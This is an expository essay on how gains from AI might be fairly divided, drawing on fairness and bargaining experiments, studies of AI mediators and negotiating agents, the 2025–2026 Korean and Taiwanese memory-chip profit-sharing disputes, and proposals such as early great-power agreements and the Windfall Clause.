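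In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing the principle that helps the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen it, about 72% of those behind the veil would have too. The researchers found an effect in four of the five studies, but not in the one that called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results only as bar charts. The usual description, which mentioned "most disadvantaged" players, may therefore explain part of the effect.

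The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose in another round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would now work against them. In the second study, 66% of people in this position who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to their choice, compared with only 30% of those who had known their field from the start. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to settle the division of AI's gains in advance. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to the principle, and about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil still abandoned it.

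The participants also explained their first choice in their own words. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and 2.5% for whether they were liberal or conservative. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and does not only test their caution. Their evidence is fairly strong, but people gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have picked a reason because it sounded respectable. The veil also had an effect when participants knew that the other players were computer programs, which don't benefit from a fair share of trees.

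Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas almost none of the student groups had chosen the difference principle. The most likely explanation is that the tree game offered only two principles, so people who wanted a guaranteed minimum with no limit above it could not choose that. Participants also decided alone, so the studies measure how similar people's judgments are but do not test whether a group could settle a dispute.

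### Dividing what people have earned

The volunteers in most of these experiments had done nothing to produce the money, but in the dispute over AI, almost everyone claims to have contributed. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied how people divide money they have helped to create in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007).

Researchers gave each of 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner, then worth about $50, and let them choose how much to invest. They randomly assigned each student a return that either doubled or quadrupled the investment. Each student then saw what a partner had invested and earned, and proposed how to divide their combined income. The researchers carried out one of the two proposals, chosen at random, so the partners did not have to agree.

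Suppose that A invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while B invests 100 and doubles it to 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide. The researchers considered three views of what would be fair:

| View of fairness | A | B | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide everything equally | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| Divide in proportion to investment | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
| Give each person what they produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

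People who hold the middle view think A deserves more for choosing to invest more, but not for being lucky with the rate of return.

The researchers had to estimate these shares because self-interest affected most of the offers. On average, students offered their partner 27% of the total, and 31% of offers were zero. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three views would require. But the researchers could still infer something about a student's view from how her offers varied. If she gave more to partners who invested more, whatever their rate of return, she probably thought fair shares depended on investment. The researchers fitted a model in which each student weighs money for herself against one view of fairness. They estimated that a typical student who believed in an equal division of 1,000 kroner would offer about 350.

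This is strong evidence for lasting disagreement, because the students were similar to one another and knew all the facts of a very simple case. If nobody changed their mind, five students chosen at random would all hold the same view only about 2% of the time, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups reached unanimity 92% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because groups can compromise, but it suggests how much harder agreement becomes once people have contributed different amounts.

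The disagreement about luck matters for AI. A company may earn ten times as much as a rival because it hired better engineers, or because it happened to release its product a month earlier. The reason would matter to people who would reward only choices, but not to those who would divide everything equally.

A few dozen Norwegian business students cannot represent everyone with a claim to AI's gains. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of research to more than 65,000 people. In the basic task, as described in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two people did a job, one received the whole payment of six dollars, and a third decided whether to redistribute it. The third person had no money at stake, so self-interest cannot explain the answers. Even so, Norway and China were at opposite ends in the inequalities that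 people found acceptable. A rule for sharing AI's gains that seemed obviously fair in one country might therefore seem unfair in the other.

### Judging fairness after taking a side

People's views of fairness also change with their interests. The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked participants to imagine that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. On average, participants who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought that worker should get $35.24, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought the other person should get $30.29. The ten-hour worker would get $35.71 under equal hourly pay and $25 under equal total pay. There is a case for each principle, and people seem to lean towards the one that favours them.

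In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed evidence that this self-serving bias is an important reason negotiations fail. In an experiment they published in 1995 with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, pairs of students read the evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They then tried to agree on a payment, knowing that both would face legal costs if a judge had to decide.

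When the students learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward. Both groups had the same evidence and knew their roles by the time they negotiated. The first group failed more often because students who already had a side gave more weight to the evidence that helped it.

This result is a problem for the view that disagreement about fairness is mostly reasonable. Conflicting evidence, vague concepts and differences in experience would have affected both sets of pairs, yet most of the failures to settle disappeared when people read the case before they were given a side. Someone who thinks disagreement is permanent can reply that the students shared a standard, since both were trying to work out what a judge would award. Investors and displaced workers have no judge whose answer both would accept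 about what share is fair.

It is too late to hide people's roles in the dispute over AI, but according to Babcock and Loewenstein, asking bargainers to think about the weaknesses of their own case can also reduce failures to agree. They also describe a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides compared their district's pay with pay in similar districts, but the unions tended to pick better-paid districts than the boards did. Strikes were more common where pay in the two sides' chosen districts differed more.

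People can also hold on to claims when there is no longer enough money to pay them. The economists Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl studied this in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005). Pairs of people took a general knowledge quiz, and the winner earned a claim to the larger part of a sum of money. The sum then turned out too small to pay both claims, so the pair had to bargain over what was left.

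Suppose the winner has a claim to 200 units and the loser to 100, but only 240 are available. If both claims shrink in proportion, the winner gets 160 and the loser 80. If each gives up the same amount, the winner gets 170 and the loser 70. If the old claims no longer count, the two might take 120 each. The old claims don't affect the split under Nash's rule, but Gächter and Riedl found that these claims influenced people's opening offers, their concessions, how long they bargained and whether they reached an agreement.

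Expecting enormous gains may give people a reason to cooperate, as Drexler hopes, but it may also make them feel entitled to a particular amount. If workers accept a plan because it promises them $100,000 each, and the gains can fund only $60,000 each, they may feel that they have lost $40,000, even if they are much richer than before.

### AI as a mediator

The best-known attempt to use AI to help people agree is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions should rest on reasons that everyone affected could accept. The system used a language model from 2022, which is far weaker than today's models.

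More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a question of public policy. An AI system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected the one with the most predicted support. The members criticised this statement and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

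This supports the view that reason can settle disputes, since people moved closer together after reading and answering each other's arguments. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a sum. Everyone in a group might approve a statement that workers who lose their jobs to AI deserve real support and that investors deserve a fair return. An investor could take "real support" to mean $10 billion a year, while a worker could take it to mean $50 billion. If the statement had to name one figure, any increase to satisfy the worker would cost the investor money.

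Approving a statement also did not commit anyone to pay for it. An experiment closer to the dispute over AI would give people different claims to a pot of money, let an AI mediator propose a division, and pay them only what they agreed to. The mediator might help by pointing out the weaknesses of each side's case, as in the experiments on self-serving bias. But workers in a dispute with an AI company would have good reason to ask who trained the mediator.

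### AI agents that follow different norms

Companies and governments may also let AI agents negotiate for them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if each side separately trains its agent to follow that side's idea of a fair result.

In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options, B and S. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent that wants the highest total will choose B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2, while one that wants the worse-off agent to get as much as possible will choose S. If they could both follow the same coin toss to choose between B and S, they would average 3 and 1.5 points, which is the result Nash's rule selects. All three results are fair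 by some serious standard. But if one agent insists on B and the other on S, they get nothing, even though neither has tried to cheat.

The researchers also used a more complicated game in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins can be picked up only by both agents together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. The agents get the highest combined payoff by always collecting these shared coins. An agent that dislikes inequality will instead expect the less favoured agent to take some coins for itself.

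The researchers scored cooperation from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by one of the agents' standards. Agents with the same norm scored 0.82 if both wanted the highest total and 0.95 if both disliked inequality. When their norms differed, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent held which norm.

The gap between these last two scores probably depends on which agent holds which norm. Suppose the less favoured agent dislikes inequality and so takes extra coins, while its partner cares only about the total. The partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. If they swap norms, the favoured agent is willing to let the other take extra coins, but the other doesn't want to, so they don't come into conflict. If so, different norms do the most harm when each side's norm favours itself. Self-serving bias makes people likely to choose such norms, and they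 could pass them on to their agents.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could change their norm when they noticed a partner following a different one. Two flexible agents scored 0.91 in the coin game. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. In the simpler game, if the first agent always insists on the highest total, a flexible second agent gives way and gets 1 point each time instead of the 2 it could have had under its own norm. The researchers argue that some of this trade-off between flexibility and protection from exploitation is unavoidable, because an agent that cooperates with every norm gives others a reason to insist on the norm they like best.

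These were small learning systems that knew each other's payoffs exactly and could not discuss which norm to follow. Language models can give reasons and make offers, but they seem to face a similar trade-off. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between language models, using instructions that people had written for a competition. Warm agents reached deals more often, but in the deals that were made, they got a smaller share and domineering agents got a larger one. A company choosing an agent for its pay talks would therefore have to decide how much money to give up to make a strike less likely.

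## How Korean chip makers and their workers divided AI profits

South Korea's chip industry is a real case of dividing AI profits, with far more at stake than in a laboratory experiment. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make most of the world's memory chips, which AI data centres need in large quantities. Shortages pushed up prices and profits in 2025 and 2026, and workers at all three companies asked for a fixed percentage of the gains.

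### From 10% at SK Hynix to 10.5% at Samsung

In September 2025, SK Hynix agreed with its unions to put 10% of its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) into a bonus pool each year for ten years. It also dropped its cap on bonuses, which had been 1,000% of base salary. Samsung still capped bonuses at 50% of annual pay. Hellard writes in *Samsung averts strike action with AI-funded bonuses for chip workers* that many employees reportedly left Samsung for SK Hynix and that union membership at Samsung surged.

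In 2026 Samsung's unions demanded 15% of operating profit for bonuses, an end to the cap on bonuses, and terms that would last more than one year. More than 48,000 employees, nearly 40% of Samsung's Korean workforce, planned to strike for 18 days from May 21, according to Liu and Seo in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*. The prime minister warned that a disruption would do serious, lasting damage to the economy. The government mediated, and the two sides reached a tentative deal on May 20, hours before the strike was due to start.

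Samsung's deal gave the chip division's employees 10.5% of the division's operating profit in Samsung shares and 1.5% in cash, according to AFP's *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026). It runs for ten years but depends on ambitious performance targets. Union members then approved it. 연합뉴스's court report *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각* gives 46,142 yes votes, which is 73.7% of the 62,616 ballots.

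### How much each worker gets

Reports differ on whether the pool is 10.5% of Samsung's operating profit or of its chip division's. The rules Samsung sent to staff in October use the chip division's profit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung chip employees to receive special stock bonuses in 2027*. The difference hardly matters this year, because the chip division earned 89.2 trillion of Samsung's 89.5 trillion won in the second quarter, as 권 and 황 (2026) report in *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*. It would matter if Samsung's phones and televisions made large profits again.

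The reported bonuses differ mainly because they describe different workers. All the chip figures below are forecasts before tax.

| Workers | Bonus for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung chip division, average | About $370,000 | AFP, May |
| Samsung memory, on a salary of 80 million won | 626 million won | Hellard, from a union source, May |
| Samsung memory, on a similar salary, with the existing bonus | 750 million won | Union estimate in Korea JoongAng Daily, October |
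| Samsung chip design and foundry, on a similar salary, with the existing bonus | 240 million won | Union estimate in Korea JoongAng Daily, October |
| SK Hynix, average | About 700 million won | Liu and Seo, May |

The October estimates are based on a profit of 370 trillion won. A pool of 10.5% of that would be 38.9 trillion won, or about 500 million won for each of the division's 78,000 employees. But Samsung will share only 40% of the pool across the whole division and will divide the other 60% among business units by performance. The division-wide share comes to about 200 million won per employee, which is most of what workers in chip design and the foundry can expect.

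Liu and Seo give the SK Hynix average next to figures for 2025, but it is a forecast for 2026. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* that it comes from dividing 10% of an expected profit of 250 trillion won among about 35,000 employees. Because exchange rates changed, reports converted the same 700 million won to $465,000 in May and $512,000 in September.

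### What each side stood to lose

If talks failed, Samsung faced a strike during a severe shortage of its product. The chip division earned nearly 1 trillion won a day in the second quarter, so 18 days without any profit would have cost about 18 trillion won. Paying 15% instead of 10.5% would have cost about 17 trillion won in 2026 alone, and the deal was to last ten years. On these figures, which came out after the deal, Samsung had good reason to compromise but also to resist the full demand. A court had already ordered safety staff to keep working at normal levels, so a strike would probably not have stopped production completely, though losing customers could have raised its cost.

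Workers had much less to lose. An employee earning 80 million won a year would have lost about 4 million won in pay during the strike. Each extra percentage point of profit in the bonus pool was worth about 47 million won to the average chip worker in one year. Under the old cap, the same employee's bonus could not have exceeded 40 million won.

These figures help explain why the two sides reached a deal, but many percentages would have been better for both than a strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggested how people settle on one of many possibilities. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such a conspicuous choice a focal point. In a negotiation, each side can expect the other to hold firm at a focal point, whereas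 conceding to an arbitrary figure may only invite demands for more concessions.

SK Hynix's 10% was a conspicuous figure for Samsung and its unions. If Samsung had offered 8%, the unions could have asked why their members deserved less than SK Hynix's workers. A settlement of 10.5% let the unions claim slightly more than SK Hynix paid while keeping Samsung close to that figure. This fits Schelling's theory, but it is weak evidence, because the extra 1.5% in cash brings the total to 12%, close to what splitting the difference between 10% and 15% would give.

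The comparison with SK Hynix could also support a much larger demand. Samsung has more than twice as many chip employees, so the same percentage of profit gives each of them less. On the later forecasts, Samsung would need to set aside about 15% of its chip profit to match SK Hynix's payment per worker. The unions may not have reached their demand this way, but both sides could call their figure equal treatment, and each had a reason to prefer the comparison that favoured it, as in the experiments on self-serving bias.

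### Samsung's other workers

Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances received Samsung shares worth about 6 million won each, around a hundredth of what some chip workers expect. Their main union had left the joint bargaining team on May 4, and the larger union excluded its members from the ratification vote. The excluded union asked a court to suspend the agreement.

The court refused in June. It held that the smaller union had given up its place in the process, and that its roughly 12,000 members could not have changed the result. Even if all of them had voted no, the 46,142 yes votes would have been about 59% of the combined membership. In May the same court had dismissed a request from five non-chip employees, who complained that five union leaders were deciding the pay of 130,000 people (김, 2026, *DX 조합원이 신청한 ‘삼성 노조 교섭중지 가처분’ 기각*). The court did not decide in either case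 whether the division of the money was fair.

The non-chip workers had serious arguments about fairness. *[르포] "37년 헌신이 부정당했다"⋯삼성전자 수원사업장 뒤덮은 7000명의 검은 물결* (황, 2026) describes a rally of about 7,000 people in July, where a man who had worked for Samsung for 37 years said the negotiations made him feel that his whole career had been denied. The organisers played a recording of a former chairman promising to share the fruits of success with employees and suppliers. They wanted Samsung to reward people for working at the company, but the bonus rules favour those in its most profitable division.

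They also disputed how Samsung measures contribution. Its non-chip business lost 800 billion won in each of the second and third quarters, and the union blames these losses partly on higher chip prices. If the phone business paid Samsung's chip business an extra 10 trillion won for the same chips, the company as a whole would earn no more, but the chip workers' share-based pool would grow by 1.05 trillion won. The union also says that management put sales and market share ahead of profit, and that workers should therefore not suffer for the losses.

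In August the union complained to a regional labour commission that the larger union had failed to represent all workers fairly. A finding of discrimination could lead to new talks (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*). The dispute continued into November, when organisers counted 10,000 people at another rally. Samsung's largest union had reportedly lost its majority status in June after its membership fell sharply. Workers applied to form a sixth and then a seventh union in November, according to 류 (2026), in *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*.

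### Shareholders and the form of payment

Some shareholders objected that the companies had not asked them before promising profits to workers. In July an investors' group filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of Samsung and SK Hynix, as Lee (2026) reports in *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals*.

Shareholders have also done well from the boom. SK Hynix plans to return more than 100 trillion won to them in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK Square plans $3.2 bil. shareholder payout from SK hynix dividends* (2026). That is at least four times the expected bonus pool. Samsung paid a dividend of 30 trillion won on November 27, and foreign investors received 51% of it, according to Shin and Lee's *Foreign investors pocket over half of Samsung's $22 billion Q3 dividend payout*.

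Samsung's shareholders have a say over its bonus that they might otherwise have lacked, because Samsung is paying it in shares. A company must now get shareholder approval before paying employees in its own stock, so Samsung needs a vote in March 2027. 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*, does not expect shareholders to refuse, but points out that Samsung has published no alternative if they do. SK Hynix's chief executive has promised to pay entirely in cash if shareholders there reject payment in stock, so a refusal would change the form of the bonus but would not save the company the money.

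Payment in shares also leaves workers with some of the risk. Samsung will set the number of shares by their average price shortly before payment, so an earlier fall does not reduce the value of a bonus. But employees can sell only a third of the shares immediately, and must hold another third for one year and the rest for two. For a bonus of 600 million won, Samsung will withhold about 297 million in tax, leaving about 303 million in shares, of which the employee cannot immediately sell about 200 million. If the share price halved while she held those, she would lose about 100 million won. Samsung's shares had fallen about 54% from their June peak by November 26, according to Soha's *Samsung làm điều chưa từng có trong lịch sử*.

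The shares carry votes, but they will give workers little control, because the whole pool after tax would buy less than 2% of Samsung's stock at that November price.

### SK Hynix reopens its ten-year deal

After Samsung chose to pay bonuses in shares, SK Hynix proposed doing the same for up to 70% of its own. Its unions replied that this would expose workers to the stock market and break an agreement less than a year old. SK Hynix's share price had fallen from 2.92 million won in June to 1.5 million in August. Negotiators agreed on 60% in shares and 40% in cash, but the production workers' unions rejected the deal on August 25 by 25 ballots. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, reports that 50.08% voted against it.

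The company raised the cash portion to 50% and held about 60 briefings to explain the terms, including protection against falls in the share price. On September 16, 57.08% voted in favour. The extra cash was worth about 70 million won to an employee expecting 700 million, so better terms as well as persuasion probably changed people's minds.

SK Hynix's bonus pool remained at 10% of profit, and the company says the scheme will continue until 2034. But Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, reports that some employees formed a fourth union in protest and individual shareholders sued the chief executive over the bonuses. The new union wanted the original cash payments, while the shareholders wanted a say over whether to pay bonuses at all.

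### The same demand with less bargaining power

Workers elsewhere in South Korea quickly made similar demands. By July, Hyundai's assembly workers were seeking up to 30% of profit and had held a partial strike, while workers at the internet company Kakao had gone on strike to demand up to 15%, according to Bloomberg's *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung’s US$400,000 bonus* (2026). Unions at a shipbuilder and a telecoms company wanted at least 30%. Many of these businesses have little to do with AI, so their workers were adopting the idea of a fixed share of profit rather than claiming part of the AI windfall.

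Courts can change how much pressure workers can put on an employer over such claims. In October, the Seoul High Court barred strikes at all nine core stages of production at the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Court Rules to protect Samsung Biologics manufacturing processes*. An earlier ruling had covered at least the final three. The October ruling reduced the workers' power to press for higher pay without weakening their case for it.

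Micron's workers in Taiwan also asked for 15% of operating profit, and Mint's *Micron reaches deal with Taiwan union amid bonus dispute* reports that they pointed to Samsung and SK Hynix. Two unions represented most of Micron's 15,000 workers there. On October 21, the larger one, in Taichung, signed a confidential agreement. The smaller one, in Taoyuan, had planned a strike of more than 2,000 people for the next day, but only a handful took part. About 70% of its members rejected the company's offer that week, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026).

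On November 12 the Taoyuan union conceded defeat. In an open letter, *拒絕參加第四次協商 美光桃園工會給會員和社會一封公開信* (李, 2026), it blamed the Taichung deal for taking away its best bargaining position. It also complained of pressure from the company, the government and prosecutors, and said workers might have to give up the right to future disputes to get their bonuses. Micron denies this, according to UA.News' *Micron union in Taiwan ends profit-sharing talks*.

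Micron had another advantage because it could invest elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Micron Says Taiwan Operations Normal as Taoyuan Union Talks End Without Deal* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Micron had almost stopped building a new plant in Taoyuan, though Micron did not confirm this. The Taichung workers got a quarterly profit-sharing bonus and higher pension contributions, but not the permanent 15%. A comparison with Samsung may have made the demand seem reasonable, but the small union did not have the power of 48,000 people threatening to stop work.

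### People without a seat

The bonuses also widened the gap between chip workers and people with no part in the negotiations. Jo Geun-jun, the head of a labour research group, told CNN that the AI boom was creating extreme polarisation between secure employees of large companies and workers without protection. Samsung's suppliers employ some of these unprotected workers, who have no claim to the bonus pool but can lose their jobs when Samsung does badly. 프레시안's *[단독] 삼성 반도체 하청 노동자 7명, 부당해고 소송 1심 전원 승소* describes seven fixed-term workers who lost their jobs with a logistics subcontractor on Samsung's chip lines before the boom. Their employer cited Samsung's weak results and automation. The workers won in court in 2026, but the subcontractor has appealed.

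Chip buyers also had no part in the negotiations, although their payments produced the profits. A US lawsuit accuses Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of jointly restricting supply to raise prices. A judge has allowed it to proceed, but the allegations remain unproven, according to IBTimes' *SK Hynix ADR Tumbles 5.5%*.

A senior official in the president's office suggested in May that the wider public should benefit through a "national dividend", and argued that the government could use the extra tax revenue from AI to support social welfare. Unlike the Sanders bill, this would not require the state to take any of the companies' stock. It would be difficult to pay everyone a large amount because so many people would share the money. If the government divided Samsung's entire 38.9 trillion won pool among about 52 million people, each would get roughly 750,000 won, about a thousandth of what a memory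 worker may receive.

The public will already get some of the bonus money through taxes, because Samsung will withhold 49.5% of it. That could raise as much as 19 trillion won, although some employees may get refunds, and the government would also have taxed the money if Samsung had kept it as profit. Spending this revenue on welfare would help people outside the chip industry without reopening the unions' agreements. As of December 2026, the national dividend was still a proposal.

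### Agreement on a percentage but not on fairness

Appeals to fairness sometimes affected the result. SK Hynix keeps its agreements with different unions broadly aligned, so its office workers can expect the 50% cash payment even though they had approved 40%. Samsung shares part of the pool across its chip division, which helps workers in less profitable units. But both groups were already close to the negotiations, and Samsung's non-chip employees had not won a comparable payment by November.

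The Korean deals look much more like bargains than reasoned agreements. Samsung's largest union argued in April that competitors were luring away the company's engineers. This gave Samsung a practical reason to pay more but did not show that any particular percentage was fair. SK Hynix's managers sought new terms within a year of promising to pay in cash. The parties could agree on a percentage without agreeing on why workers deserved it, and that percentage then gave other workers a reason to ask for more.

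A fairer process might still have succeeded. In this one, everyone already knew which company and division they worked for, and nobody asked an impartial panel to decide. Samsung's non-chip union now wants a guaranteed place in the 2027 talks. Kim Bo-ra, a union official, said in 연합뉴스's *삼성전자 DX노조, 수원사업장 앞 집회…'공정한 보상체계' 요구* that getting a channel to discuss pay matters more for now than the amount.

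## Whether an agreement made in advance would hold

Unlike the two sides in Korea, governments and AI companies could agree on shares now, while nobody knows who will lead. Any of them could end up behind, so they would not have to imagine a veil of ignorance.

### Sharing before anyone has won

Suppose two powers, A and B, compete to lead in AI, each with an even chance of winning. The winner would get 95% of the world's resources and the loser 5%. If they measure utility by the logarithm of what they hold, as Drexler does, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed share of √(0.95 × 0.05), or 21.8%. Both gain from any split that gives each of them more than that, so A's share could be anything between 21.8% and 78.2%.

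Uneven odds do not rule out a deal. If both accept that A has an 80% chance of winning, A wants at least 52.7% and B will take anything above 9.0%. But if each thinks it has the 80% chance, each wants at least 52.7%, so no deal can satisfy both. The lawsuit experiment suggests this is a real danger, because people who already have a side tend to overrate their own case.

The powers must also dislike risk to gain from an equal split. If each valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth as much to it as a guaranteed half.

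Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a more extreme case, in which the United States or China gets far enough ahead to take almost everything. The winner controls 10,000 units and the loser one. With even odds of winning, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing, so a deal has a surplus of 9,800. The two powers could keep 4,500 units each, give 1,000 to the rest of the world, and still prefer the deal to a race.

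Forethought compares this uncertainty to Rawls's and Harsanyi's veil of ignorance but calls it only partial, because the American government knows which country it governs and has some idea of how its companies are doing. A deal made at even odds may look like one that impartial people would choose. As the odds shift, the terms favor the stronger side, and the deal is plainly a product of bargaining.

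### What waiting would cost

Forethought argues that the powers should settle early, because the surplus shrinks as the winner becomes clearer.

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

If both powers are rational and have the same information, neither can expect the odds to move in its favor while it waits, because it would already have included any expected change in its estimate. Suppose A has a 90% chance today, and news next year will move this to 99% or 81% with equal probability. The surplus would be 879 at 99% and 8,256 at 81%, so waiting would reduce the expected surplus from 6,016 to about 4,570.

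A might still prefer to wait. If the powers always divide the surplus equally, A gets 6,989 units by settling now. If it waits, it gets either 9,560 or 5,866, a gamble worth about 7,490 to it. B gets 3,011 by settling now, but waiting is worth only about 1,350 to B. So B can offer A 7,500 units today and keep 2,500, which both would prefer to waiting.

This argument assumes that the powers agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, waiting may help, because a public test of their systems could show both that A is ahead. They could then make a deal that their overconfidence had prevented, although B would have lost its chance at equal terms.

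Private individuals could make early deals too. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will have 100 units each if AI makes the economy boom and ten each if it does not, with even odds. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob is cautious and values each extra unit less the more he has. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in a boom, and she agrees to pay him eight otherwise. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but his worst result improves from ten to 18, and he is better off if the value he places on his units is logarithmic.

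Workers who fear for their jobs might want to buy this kind of protection from investors, but the law could limit what they can offer in return. Courts in common-law countries generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet, so a worker could stake her savings but probably not a public payment that Congress has not yet created.

Forethought also describes trades over moral questions. Someone who would value money far more if a certain moral theory proved correct could make a trade that leaves them with more in that case and less otherwise. An AI system that both parties trusted would judge whether later research supported the theory.

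### The case against settling early

An early deal may be fair given what people know at the time and still be a mistake, because they do not yet understand what they are giving up. A person might sell her claim to future resources because she cannot imagine wanting more than she has, then discover uses for them that she cares about deeply. If AI has replaced her job by then, she cannot earn the money to buy the claim back.

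Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about stock markets, and sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. The equal division at the start did little to prevent a very unequal result.

Governments could test whether people understand a deal before they sign it, let a court cancel a deal that was clearly foolish given what the parties could have known, or stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their claim on future resources. The cap looks the most robust because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge other people's wisdom. With a 10% cap, most Russians would have kept 90% of their vouchers.

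Governments could make the deal temporary so that they can correct early mistakes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove to be. But a short agreement offers less protection if one side becomes much stronger before the review, because the new terms will reflect its strength. Both sides may also race to improve their position before the old terms expire.

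Forethought cautiously favours allowing some early deals, especially those between great powers. This is reasonable for dividing power, since an equal split that turns out to be mistaken does less harm than one side taking everything. The same argument is less convincing as a reason to settle every detail of who owns what.

### Holding the winner to the deal

In the first example, the winner would have 50% of the world's resources if it kept its promise to split them equally, but could have 95% if it broke that promise. Only a very large penalty would outweigh that gain. Bad publicity and ordinary sanctions would not, so agreeing early does not solve the commitment problem.

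One way to make an agreement hold is to prevent anyone from winning outright. The two powers would grow in step, inspect each other and retaliate against small breaches. Cold War arms treaties relied on similar checks by satellites and inspectors, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable. Such an arrangement works only if each power can see what the other is doing and no single breach is decisive.

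Forethought also suggests AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the government that built them. The other government would have to verify that such a system worked as described, which may be as hard as verifying the original promise. The two governments could instead build a joint force strong enough to punish either of them, but whoever captured that force could then dominate both. More slowly, they could merge some of their functions until leaving became very difficult, as European Union members did with trade policy and many later did with currency.

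Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible but more hopeful than not. Much of that hope depends on AI tools that do not exist yet, and the powers would have to trust those tools early, while they were still untested.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can promise to share its gains without waiting for a treaty. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit to donating part of any extreme profits, and that they make this commitment before any of them has a serious chance of earning such profits. The amount would depend on the size of a company's yearly profit relative to gross world product, the world's total economic output.

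| Part of yearly profit, measured against world output | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

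These thresholds are high. If world output is about $120 trillion, Samsung's forecast 2026 chip profit of about $270 billion (at September's exchange rate) would reach the second bracket. Samsung would owe about $1.5 billion, and its bonus pool for chip workers is nearly 20 times as large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report, treats profits of at least 1% of world output as a windfall. That would be $1.2 trillion a year, so the clause would do nothing about most of the inequality that people complain about now.

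Signing would cost a company little. By the 2019 paper's calculation, a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards has a present cost of about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $447 million in that year alone, or $414 million in the 2010 dollars used in the paper's example. The low expected cost is also the main legal argument for the clause. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts judge a donation by what the directors knew when they promised it.

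The paper compares the Windfall Clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax, although the company had been worth only $100 million earlier that year. The comparison also suggests a weakness of the clause, because Zuckerberg ran the company and had every reason to make sure it honoured his options, while the people who would benefit from a Windfall Clause would not run the company that owed them money.

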